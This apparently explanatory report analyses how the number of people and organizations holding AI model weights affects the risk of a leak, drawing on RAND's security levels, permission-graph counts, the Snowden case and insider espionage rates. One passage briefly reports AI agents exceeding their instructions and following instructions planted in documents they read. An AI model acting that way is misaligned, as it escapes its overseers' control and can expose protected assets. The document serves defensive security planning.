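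The result for identical performers also leaves out the harm a leak would do to people outside the program. RAND warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have effects far beyond its own organization. If a leak harmed the public as much as it harmed all the performers together, the best level of risk in the weakest-link case would be half the level that identical performers choose.

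Organizations may also differ in how much they stand to lose. Varian's model of attack and defense uses the ratio of each side's cost of effort to its prize. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps trying. A thief's prize is the same at every organization, because each copy is the whole model. But a university that uses the weights for one project has much less to lose than the company that trained them, so a thief might give up on the company and persist at the university.

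Some organizations may prefer to limit their own losses rather than help protect the group. In *Secure or Insure?*, each player can spend on protection, which helps the group, or on insurance, which reduces only its own loss. When the group's security depends on its weakest member, all the players can protect themselves well, but if one stops, the others' protection is wasted and they turn to insurance. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group "the slightest rumor that one player may defect" is enough to cause a collapse. If each player independently has a 1% chance of giving up on protection, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% with ten players and 63% with a hundred. In *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) let the players differ and found that if insurance is cheaper than protection for even one player,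 the group cannot reach full protection.

An organization that holds the weights might insure itself against financial loss from a leak, or build its products on a different model so that a leak would hardly affect it. Either choice would be sensible for that organization but bad for the others.

In the weakest-target game, players who escape the attack lose nothing, so each tries to stay slightly better protected than the weakest player. Grossklags and colleagues found that in almost all settings, players spend more than is best for the group. A central planner would instead leave one player exposed or set up a decoy (a honeypot). The game fits weights poorly, because a leak at the weakest performer harms the careful ones too. It may fit performers that mainly want to avoid blame. They would aim to be better protected than the worst performer, which requires little security if the worst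 is very poorly protected.

Security does not always steadily improve or worsen as the number of defenders grows. In *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), a defender that protects itself well makes an attack less likely to spread to others, but also drives the attacker toward them. When the defenders' systems depend heavily on one another, splitting the defense among a moderate number of defenders leads to serious under-investment, while splitting it among many can come close to the best result. There is little reason to expect the same recovery when the organizations hold copies of one model. An organization that diverts a thief to another holder still has its model stolen, so it has no incentive to outspend the others.

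### What standards and liability change

A minimum standard acts directly on the weakest performer. In the program with nine performers at 0.5% and one at 10%, a rule that no performer's risk may exceed 1% would lower the chance of a leak from 14% to 5.4%, and only the weakest performer would have to improve. If all ten performers had a risk of 1.45%, the same rule would lower the chance of a leak from 13.6% to 9.6%, and all of them would have to improve.

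Liability would make an organization pay for the harm that its poor security causes to others. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) describes such a rule as attractive in theory, and also designs a system in which users exchange messages about their security investments until they reach the best level for the group. But Varian found that strict liability, where a party pays whether or not it was careless, doesn't generally work when security depends on the least careful party. In that case everyone needs to take care, and a party that expects full compensation for its losses has little reason to.

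His solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care at the level best for the group, and a party that falls short pays the others' losses if the system fails. In the earlier example, the standard would be the effort that reduces the risk to 1.45%. If the costly tenth performer did less, it would face the losses of all ten, and with ten times as much at stake it would want to reduce the risk to 1%. It therefore meets the standard but does no more, because further effort would be wasted while the others stay at the standard. Under the rule, everyone also knows what effort to expect from the others, which makes it easier to avoid outcomes where each does little because the others do little.

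Liability is harder to apply to stolen weights than to an ordinary accident. The theft may never be discovered, and if the performers hold identical copies, the file doesn't show which of them lost it. A performer may also be unable to pay for the harm. A program that relied on liability alone would therefore be taking a large risk. Inspecting performers before they receive a copy, and again while they hold it, doesn't require catching a thief, but the inspectors must be able to tell whether security is good in practice or only well documented.

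### The case for spreading the weights

The formula assumes that performers learn nothing from one another, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose a thief tries ten performers in turn, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of detection. If the performer that detects an attempt warns the rest and they shut the thief out, the chance of a theft falls from 4.9% to 2.2%. With a hundred performers it would be only about 2.5%, instead of 39%, because someone would probably raise the alarm before the thief got far. Such warnings are the strongest reason to think that risk might grow much more slowly than the number of performers. But performers may be reluctant to admit to a break-in, and warnings help only against a thief who repeats recognizable methods, so they do little about an insider who acts once.

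Defenders of dispersal also say that a single site is a single point of failure, which is true of the risk that the weights are destroyed. If each of two independent sites has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy to fire or sabotage, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01%. But keeping the weights secret requires every copy to stay secure. An encrypted backup in a vault would provide most of the protection against destruction without giving another fifty people access.

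A single site may also attract stronger attacks. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them, but it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought doesn't know how these effects balance. It adds that a government could provide strong security to several projects, or require it of them.

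Forethought also notes that some exposure grows with the number of projects and some with their total size. Suppose that half of each performer's 0.5% risk comes from its 50 staff and half from its copy of the weights and its systems. Merging ten such performers into one site with 500 staff would keep all of the staff risk but only a tenth of the rest, cutting the total from 4.9% to 2.7%. The merger would therefore lower the risk unless it made the weights nearly twice as easy or as tempting to steal. The case for fewer sites is stronger here than in Forethought's comparison of rival projects, where a theft from one project leaves the others' models secret. The performers all hold the same model, so a theft from any of them exposes it.

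Consolidating the copies of the weights wouldn't protect algorithmic insights. In a follow-up study, RAND says these exist in code, documents and people's heads and can leak through a conversation, whereas a developer can keep weights on secured servers.

Finally, a leak can become more likely when the organizations that hold the weights run different software. If each software product has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that a thief can use, ten organizations that all run the same product have a 2% chance of exposure, while ten that run different products have an 18% chance that at least one is exposed. Different software might also make theft harder, since a thief would have to learn ten systems. Such diversity helps keep some of the systems running, and Grossklags and colleagues cite several proposals to use it to make networks more resilient.

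Stealing a model is harder when the thief needs a part from every organization that holds it. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of a building plan, spread across a company's network, that is worth much more to an attacker complete than in pieces. If no organization holds the whole model, a thief needs every part, and leaks are independent, then the chance of a complete theft is the product of each organization's chance of a leak, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. That chance falls with each additional organization that holds a part.

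## Expert judgement: RAND's security levels and their limits on access

The calculations so far have used invented figures for the chance that a person or an organization leaks the weights. One alternative is to ask people who protect secrets for a living. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at companies that build the most capable models, and four more had worked at such companies. Six came from government national security work, six from the information security industry, and only two were specialists in insider threats. The experts gave no figure for how likely a holder is to leak, but they discussed how many holders there should be and disagreed sharply.

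### What RAND asked

RAND began by listing ways to steal weights from published sources and the interviews. It kept a method if it found a real attack that used it, if several experts vouched for attacks using it that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. That left 38 methods. Five work through people or the organization's leaders: bribery, extortion, training an agent to apply for a job, putting pressure on the organization (through an investor, for example), and getting its executives to agree to hand over access. Four involve stealing or misusing logins. The other 29 range from software flaws to armed break-ins.

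The experts then scored how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score represented the rough chance that one operation could carry out the method against an average technology company with only basic security. A method counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them required several other methods. Most experts commented on a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The final scores are a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

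These scores can't be converted into a chance of a leak per holder, because they describe an imagined company with no stated number of staff and don't measure how often anyone tries to steal the weights. They also describe the company before it adopts the stronger protections the study recommends, so they don't show how much safer those protections would make it. Experts saw tentative scores before giving further feedback, which may have made their answers more alike.

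The method is better at establishing which attacks are possible and where experts disagree. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. They also largely agreed about digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on bribery, extortion, break-ins and tampered supplies. They therefore disagreed most about some of the attack routes that depend most on how many people have access, though they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

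### How access narrows at higher levels

RAND used the scores and further rounds of consultation to describe the protection needed against each category of attacker, on a scale from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Who may reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Relevant groups of employees |
| SL2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Relevant employees, including the full development team |
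| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | The SL3 limits, and no third parties |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | The SL4 limits, and nobody unsupervised |

At SL2, a developer has to keep the weights on servers, log every sensitive interaction and require hardware security keys, but it can give access to everyone on the team that develops the model. Researchers may copy the weights to another server under the same rules, and the security team may not know about every copy. SL2 is meant to stop outsiders, and RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

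SL3 is the first level to address insider threats and to limit how many people have access, with lower limits for more dangerous kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run any code on the weights through a system with an output limit, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nobody has permanent access, security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, and everyone with access to the weights goes through extensive screening every six months.

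RAND gives no calculation for these limits and says it settled its recommendations by adapting to expert feedback rather than following a strict formula. The limits are reasonable guides, but a fifty-first person adds about as much risk as the fiftieth did, so there is no reason to think that a program becomes unsafe by admitting one more.

The limits allow 170 people some form of powerful access if the three groups don't overlap, but only 100 if the 20 are among the 50 and the 50 among the 100. The study is also written for individual AI organizations. If ten performers each held a copy and applied the limit of 50, all ten would comply, yet 500 people could work directly with the same model. A program that shares its weights therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each performer.

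SL4 restricts what each person with access can do and vets them more closely, but it does not lower the limit on how many people can have access. Guards and digital systems must ensure that no one person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval. People with direct access go through a program comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. Third parties may never have access, which is hard to reconcile with giving copies to outside universities or contractors.

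At SL5, even authorized people can't interact with the system alone, and if someone loses an encryption key, no emergency procedure can recover it. The people who handle the weights may also get bodyguards and support from counterintelligence agencies to make it harder to threaten them.

RAND also proposes storing the weights inside specialized devices that can run and adapt the model but can't output the weights. It expects organizations that run a model on their own premises to use such devices. If the devices worked, a developer could supply ten performers without giving ten more groups of people access to the weights, and the number of performers would affect the risk of a leak much less. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and the devices wouldn't stop someone from extracting information through the model's ordinary answers.

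### The dispute over the "low tens"

The experts disagreed in particular about how many people should have access. Some strongly asserted that weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND doesn't say how many took each side.

Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, argued for keeping access lists short in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He doubted that the head of any leading AI company could name 50 employees and be 98% confident that each wouldn't steal the weights, given what the weights are worth and the possibility of bribery, extortion or ideological persuasion. Even with 50 such people, he said, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 37% (more precisely, 36%), which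 leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak.

His 2% figure illustrates how well anyone can know a colleague, rather than measuring how often people steal. He didn't say what period it covers. If it were a yearly rate, a company with 50 holders would lose its weights in almost two years out of three. That calculation also treats the holders as independent, which overstates the chance of a leak if they share the same risks.

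The case for a short list depends heavily on this figure. The table uses Nevo's formula with three different values.

| Chance that each holder leaks | 100 holders | 50 holders | 20 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 50 | 87% | 64% | 33% |

If Nevo's figure of 2% per holder is right, cutting the list to the low tens isn't enough. Twenty holders still have a one-in-three chance of a leak, and three have a 6% chance. If the figure is 1 in 10,000, going from 100 holders to 20 removes less than one percentage point of risk, and a developer might reasonably prefer to let the other 80 researchers keep their access and stay productive. The case for the cut is strongest in between, at about 1 in 1,000, where it reduces the risk from almost 10% to 2%. Experts who disagreed about the right number of holders may therefore have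 been disagreeing about how far people can be trusted, or about how much risk is acceptable, without stating either figure.

They may also have had different kinds of access in mind. RAND suggests that developers can ease the conflict between security and productivity by giving people more restricted ways to work with the weights. If a restricted interface stops nine out of ten attempts by a dishonest researcher to take the file, a hundred researchers who use it add about as much risk as ten who can copy the weights freely. The developer can then keep its staff and save the strictest limits for the few people who need full access.

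This compromise is sensible, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the experts also disagreed about whether limits on output work. Some called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate work. Someone who doubts the interfaces has good reason to keep demanding a short list of people with access. In their summary, Nevo and colleagues recommend both measures as urgent priorities. They think most of their urgent recommendations, which also include insider threat programs, are feasible within about a year.

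### Why a short list can't make up for other gaps

According to RAND, a developer can't make up for a long access list with better software, or for poor software with a small staff. Different kinds of attack often give a thief separate paths to the weights, and he needs only one. In RAND's example, a system with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose the weights if a less secure copy exists somewhere else. Similarly, spending more to keep out unauthorized code doesn't stop someone from walking into the building or bribing an engineer.

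As with a careless performer, one large weakness can limit how much a shorter list of holders reduces the risk. Suppose a developer has 100 holders who together create a 1% chance of a leak in a year, a forgotten backup that creates a 10% chance, and other weaknesses that create another 1%. If the three are independent, the total is 11.8%. Cutting the list to 20 holders lowers it only to 11.1%. Deleting the backup instead lowers it to 2.0%, and then cutting the list lowers it to 1.2%.

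The shorter access list lowers the developer's risk by about 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points whether or not the backup exists. That is only 6% of the risk while the backup exists, but 40% once it is gone. Head count therefore matters most, relative to other factors, at organizations that have already fixed their more basic problems. A small team is weak evidence of safety if nobody has checked for stray copies of the weights.

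When a thief has to defeat several protections to reach the weights, a strong one can make up for a weak one. If two independent barriers each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, both fail once in a hundred attempts. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. These layers give less protection against insiders, whose jobs may already have taken them past several. One more person with access can therefore add more risk than one more outsider who wants to steal the weights.

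### Which insiders a developer promises to stop

By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had published voluntary frameworks that set precautions according to a model's dangers. RAND observed that such frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but had not yet specified concrete security measures. RAND offered its own levels as a rough blueprint.

Whether a developer has to worry about how many people are on its access list depends on which attackers it wants to defend against. A developer that aims for SL2 does not promise protection against insiders. One that aims for SL3 promises protection against disgruntled employees, and RAND's example of an insider at this level is a senior member of the research team. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against, and RAND's description of the attackers at SL4 and SL5 includes state-backed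 professionals in human intelligence.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders from the threats its security standard must protect against. Excluding state-controlled employees is broadly compatible with RAND's SL3, but excluding sophisticated insiders may not be, depending on how many senior or technically skilled employees the term covers. A company can meet a standard with these exclusions while many such people have access to the weights, even though they still add to the probability of a leak. Anyone comparing developers' commitments should therefore check which employees each one excludes before looking at its security level.

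### Know-how that nobody can put in one place

The 2024 levels are for protecting model weights, but developers also have valuable know-how, such as a better way to train a model or prepare its data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in July 2026, adapts the five levels to this know-how. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The study drew on consultations with 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely.

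Their list has 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from the earlier study. The six additions include drawing an insight out of someone in conversation, reading it from a screen over an employee's shoulder, and learning it from a former employee. A developer can't confine know-how to secured servers the way it can weights, and some of the most valuable ideas can be stated briefly. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An output limit that would hold back a terabyte of weights for years would not stop a few sentences from getting out.

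Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that, in general, the more employees or contractors who work with an insight, the higher the risk that it leaks. They don't estimate how quickly the risk rises. Their method couldn't have shown this, because their experts rated each attack as feasible or not, and the study converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5.

Staff turnover increases the number of people who know an insight, even if the team stays the same size. If 100 people at a company know a training technique, and 20 of them leave and are replaced each year, 200 people would know it after five years. An access list for weights covering the same 100 posts would still have only 100 names. Former employees add risk only for as long as the insight stays valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may do so for years.

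RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that each person has only what their work requires. At the second level, teams do this informally. At the third, they keep lists of each compartment's members and sign separate confidentiality agreements. The fourth level adds encryption between compartments, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

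If a company divides 100 researchers equally among ten compartments, only ten people can leak any given insight, instead of 100. The chance that somebody leaks something stays the same, but a single leak reveals only a tenth of what the company knows. Someone with access to a full copy of the weights, however, can leak all of them.

Compartments seriously hamper research, where people often need to combine ideas from several fields. The strictest level also rules out remote work on the insights and includes on-site living quarters among its measures. In the discussions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held, experts generally didn't dispute the need for strong security or its drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the drawbacks for a particular organization. Experts with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity were more likely than those from the intelligence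 community to question expensive physical defenses, such as shielded rooms.

A company may protect its weights more strongly than its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and SL2 for know-how. But access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a list of the people who could leak know-how is incomplete without those who can read the weights.

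## Counting who can reach the weights

RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are useful only to a developer that knows how many people can reach its weights. Counting only the researchers with permission to use the weights almost always gives too low a number, because other people usually maintain the machines, manage the logins and write some of the software that loads the model. If the true number is three times the official count, the risk is about three times the estimate.

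### Holders who aren't on the list

Infrastructure engineers look after the servers and storage. Someone with full control of a machine can normally read any file on it, unless the file is encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. Reliability engineers, who respond when a service fails, need similar access at short notice because restoring the service may require copying the model to a new machine.

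Identity administrators, who manage permissions and passwords, can give themselves access even if they have never opened the weights file. Security staff often use software installed on every machine to investigate break-ins. Much of this software can run commands and fetch files remotely, so the security team may have some of the widest access in the laboratory.

Some people with access are not employees of the developer. A storage vendor's technician may have a remote login for repairs, or may carry a failed disk out of the building with data still on it. Contractors can have the same permissions as employees without appearing in the staff directory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research received employee-level access in 2024. Such access may not include the weights, but an outsider who has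 it should be counted whenever an employee with the same access would be.

A developer that rents servers from a cloud company may also have to count the people who run them, depending on how the servers are designed. Amazon says it designed its Nitro servers to give its own staff no access to customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. A customer that hosts its own copy of the model usually adds more people to the count, because it has its own administrators, security team and repair contractors.

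Some logins belong to programs. For example, a service account lets a server load the model when the server starts. The account's password may be stored in a configuration file, and anyone who can read that file can log in as the program.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, often work under an employee's login. If an engineer starts ten agents this way, the login gains ten users but the access list stays the same. An agent may exceed its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, or follow instructions a stranger planted in a document it reads. Agents also change the code that handles the weights. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026), Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and OpenAI raised the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold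 in six months.

### Edward Snowden's reach

Edward Snowden, whose leak is one of the three cases Grimes used to estimate leak rates, is the best-documented example of an administrator with access to more than his job required. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), he worked in technical support at the NSA's site in Hawaii in 2012 and sometimes moved large numbers of files between servers.

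In July 2012, Snowden began downloading documents in bulk with tools that the NSA provided for administrators. He then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, which his job did not require. He also asked several colleagues for their logins so that he could open files his own account couldn't. According to the Committee, none of his methods for gathering files needed advanced computer skills. The NSA's alerts for abnormal traffic did not go off, because moving large amounts of data was part of his job. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was unusually full and asked about it, but he gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

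In late March 2013 he moved to a different contractor, in a job that let him read more documents. His new desk didn't have the kind of workstation he had used to take files out, so he went back after hours to his old desk, a twenty-minute drive away. A review of either job alone would have underestimated how much he could take, because he was using access from both. The Committee says he removed about 1.5 million documents.

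The Committee was hostile to Snowden and did not interview him. It did not interview his co-workers either, but relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. Its findings about his permissions draw on the NSA's own reconstruction, so they are more reliable than its judgements of his character and motives.

The NSA did not know how many other people had similar powers. In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of seven measures the agency took after the leak. Before the leak, the agency had tracked its privileged users, meaning people with more access than normal work requires, in a manually kept spreadsheet. Officials no longer had the spreadsheet when auditors asked for it. The agency's list of people allowed to move data on removable media, such as USB drives, had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

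The agency then tried to shrink both groups. It withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply, and it required everyone who wanted to move data on removable media to submit a request. Both groups grew anyway. The numbers are blacked out in the public version of the audit, but the auditors describe a "continued and consistent increase" in privileged users once people began to enroll again. They also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, so anyone who could enter the room had physical access to the servers.

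An AI developer that hasn't deliberately counted its administrators is unlikely to have a better record of them than an intelligence agency has. Asking managers for a list also doesn't work well, because managers know what people's jobs require but may not know what their accounts allow, which is what mattered in Snowden's case.

### Following the permissions

A more reliable method is to start with the copies of the weights and work backwards. For each copy, the developer lists the accounts that can read it, the programs that read it, and the people who can change those programs' code or settings, since they might make a program send the weights elsewhere. The developer then checks who can log in to each account and who can grant each permission. This adds more accounts to the list, and the developer checks those in the same way.

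Computer scientists call this a graph search. Accounts, machines and files are points, and permissions are arrows between them. Let R₀ be the set of accounts that can read a copy directly. R₁ adds every account that can take control of one in R₀, for example by resetting its password or changing the code it runs, and every account that can give another account permission to read the weights. R₂ extends R₁ in the same way. Since an organization has a limited number of accounts, the set eventually stops growing, and the final set is the organization's effective access. Security testers already use software such as BloodHound to run similar searches on Microsoft's system for managing users.

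Some actions require two people. If a colleague must approve every change to the code that loads the weights, an engineer can't follow that arrow alone. The developer should therefore search once for people acting alone and once for pairs. The first search should include anyone who can skip the approval in an emergency. It should also include any engineer who controls an agent running under a colleague's login, because he can use the agent to approve his own change.

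Finally, the developer has to convert the number of accounts into a number of people, since one engineer may have three accounts and six technicians may share one. Some people also appear on several lists. The Inspector General noted, for example, that the NSA could double-count users who had both privileged access and permission to move data.

### A laboratory with 60 named researchers

A hypothetical laboratory has 60 researchers on its official access list. One copy of its weights is used for research, one is in backup storage, one handles customers' requests on a cloud company's servers, and one is hosted by a customer. The figures below are illustrative, and the table counts people who can reach the weights without anyone else's approval.

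| Group | People found | Already counted | New | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named researchers | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Engineers who run the machines and storage | 22 | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Engineers who can change the code that reads the weights | 30 | 18 | 12 | 92 |
| People who can read a service account's password | 40 | 22 | 18 | 110 |
| Identity administrators and security staff | 14 | 4 | 10 | 120 |
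| Help-desk staff who can reset the identity administrators' passwords | 8 | 0 | 8 | 128 |
| Vendors' technicians and contractors | 9 | 0 | 9 | 137 |
| Outside evaluators | 5 | 0 | 5 | 142 |
| The cloud company's operators | 16 | 0 | 16 | 158 |
| The hosting customer's administrators | 12 | 0 | 12 | 170 |

The laboratory has 170 holders, nearly three times as many as its official list shows. Adding up the groups without removing duplicates would give 216. If each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak in a year, the annual risk is 1.7%, compared with 0.6% when counting only the holders on the list.

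The search finds the help-desk staff only because it continues past the first few steps. They can't open the weights or change who may open them, but they can reset the password of someone who can. It is also surprising that 40 people can read the service account's password. Perhaps an engineer put it in a shared configuration file years ago because the program needed it and the file was convenient.

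The number of new people in each row depends on the order of the search, but the total doesn't. If the laboratory had checked the service account's password first, that row would have shown all 40 people as new. The overlap matters when the laboratory tries to shorten the list, because someone with two routes to the weights stays on it until both are closed. If none of the 18 new people in that row has another route, moving the password to a secure store takes all of them off the list without removing anything they need for their work.

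The search covers one day's permissions, which become outdated as engineers join projects, vendors change and new copies appear. The NSA's numbers rose after its review, which is a good reason to repeat the search regularly and to withdraw old permissions automatically when somebody changes jobs.

The table leaves out AI agents because whether to count them depends on the purpose of the count. They don't belong in a count of people a foreign agency might bribe. But a count of the routes an outsider could use to get in should include, as a separate route, each agent that can reach the weights and reads material from outside, even if it shares a login with its owner.

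### Why holders don't all count equally

In the total of 170, an engineer who can copy the file in an afternoon counts the same as a researcher who can take out a gigabyte a month. To allow for the difference, the laboratory can estimate, for each holder, the chance p that in a given year the holder tries to steal the weights or a thief takes over the holder's account, and the chance f that the attempt succeeds. The yearly risk is then roughly the sum of p × f over all holders.

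If p is the same for everyone, the laboratory can add up the values of f to get the number of unrestricted holders who would create the same risk. Suppose f is 1 for anyone who can copy the file freely, 0.5 for people who must first change some code or a permission, which a colleague may notice, and 0.1 for people who work under an output limit, close supervision or a design such as Nitro. These values are also invented. Suppose that ten of the 60 named researchers can copy the file freely and the other 50 work under an output limit.

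| Group | People | f | Equivalent unrestricted holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who can copy the file | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Researchers under an output limit | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Engineers who run the machines and storage | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| People who can read the service account's password | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Engineers who can change the code | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Identity administrators, security staff and help desk | 18 | 0.5 | 9 |
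| Vendors, contractors, evaluators and cloud operators | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |
| The hosting customer's administrators | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 170 | | 83 |

The 170 people are equivalent to 83 unrestricted holders, which gives a yearly risk of 0.8%. The official list happens to imply a similar risk, 0.6%, but anyone relying on it would focus on the wrong people, because researchers account for only 15 of the 83. Putting the last ten researchers behind the output limit would reduce the total to 74, while securing the service account's password would reduce it to 65.

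The value of f for people under an output limit assumes that each person acts alone. As in RAND's example of a monthly quota, a thief who controls many researchers' accounts can combine their allowances. Under a site-wide limit of 10 gigabytes a month, stealing a 100-gigabyte copy takes ten months no matter how many accounts the thief controls. A site-wide limit therefore does more than personal quotas to keep the risk from growing with the number of people who have access.

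Neither kind of limit restrains someone who can change it, so an administrator of the output limit should have an f close to 1 unless someone else has to approve the change.

### What developers have disclosed

Public statements from developers are far less detailed than this. In October 2023, OpenAI told VentureBeat that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner, Microsoft. Meta had committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function" requires it. Neither statement includes the number of people with access.

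Staff totals are a poor substitute for a count of the people who can reach the weights. A total can include many employees who can't reach them, and it leaves out cloud operators, vendors and customers. Late in 2023, Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that OpenAI had grown from 375 to 770 employees since February, and Anthropic from 85 to 300 since the start of the year. Those figures are almost three years old, so they are also a poor guide to either company today.

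In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard covers. It defined them as insiders who have persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. Because it includes people who can request access, the definition comes close to describing effective access, but its scope depends on which systems count and who is an insider.

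In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Habryka argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. An Anthropic employee replied that he understood "insiders" to include people with authorized access at partner companies. Habryka estimated that this definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Both figures are an outsider's guesses. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of a leak that year is 0.5% with 50 people and 26% with 3,000, so much of the estimated risk depends on who counts as an insider.

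The employee disputed the larger figure but didn't give one of his own. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, and thought the definition covered more people inside Anthropic than outside it. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy used broader words. He also pointed out that someone with authorized access may still be unable to take the weights away, which is the reason for estimating f separately. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gave no number either. He said that the company's protections extended to all its cloud environments but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

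They also disagreed about whether the cloud companies' managers are a threat. Habryka guessed there was a 6% chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would think it worth trying to steal a competitor's weights in the next year. The Anthropic employee didn't think these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives were likely to approve such a theft given AI's current abilities. If Habryka's figure is even roughly right, one executive's decision could matter more than dozens of individuals with access, and counting operators would miss it.

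The people who can reach copies on government networks are probably even harder to count from outside, because the staff list of a classified network may be secret. The developer may not know how many administrators and repair contractors can reach its model there.

AI safety laws have not yet filled the gap. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly to a state office on the risks of using their models internally. According to Transformer, an earlier version of the bill would have made these reports public, but lawmakers dropped the requirement after companies opposed it. The law also doesn't specify what the reports must contain, so a developer can comply without counting the people, service accounts and agents that can reach its weights.

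## Insider records: how often trusted people steal or leak

Estimating the risk of a leak requires the number of people who can reach the weights and p, the chance that any one of them steals or leaks in a given year. The examples so far have used invented values for p. The longest public record of trusted people who broke that trust comes from American espionage cases, and the US government also publishes how many people it has cleared to see its secrets. Dividing the yearly number of cases by the number of cleared people gives a base rate, the average number of cases per cleared person per year.

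### From 209 spies to a yearly rate

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offenses. The Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) collected the cases. Most of the 209 were convicted, but the list also includes people who defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors, if the evidence against them was clear.

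The number of Americans with a security clearance, which makes them eligible to see classified information, has mostly stayed between 3 and 5 million since the mid-1980s. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, put it at 4.3 million in *The Government's Program for Protecting National Security Information* (1985), excluding the staff of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the NSA. It was 3.2 million in 1993, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security*, and 5.15 million in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million* (2014). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which now keeps the official total, reported 4,243,937 for October 2019 in its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020).

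The 209 cases over 69 years come to about three caught spies a year. With 4 million cleared people, that is 0.76 per million per year. But 62 of the 209 had no clearance when they began spying, and Herbig could not establish the status of nine more. The other 138 come to two a year, or 0.5 per million.

The division is also rough because only 2.9 million of the people ODNI counted in 2019 had access to secrets. The rest were only eligible for access, and leaving them out would raise the rate by about half. Older totals are also unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists noted that an official estimate of 2.4 million in 2009 had missed more than a million people. More recently, GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee the clearance process and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete.

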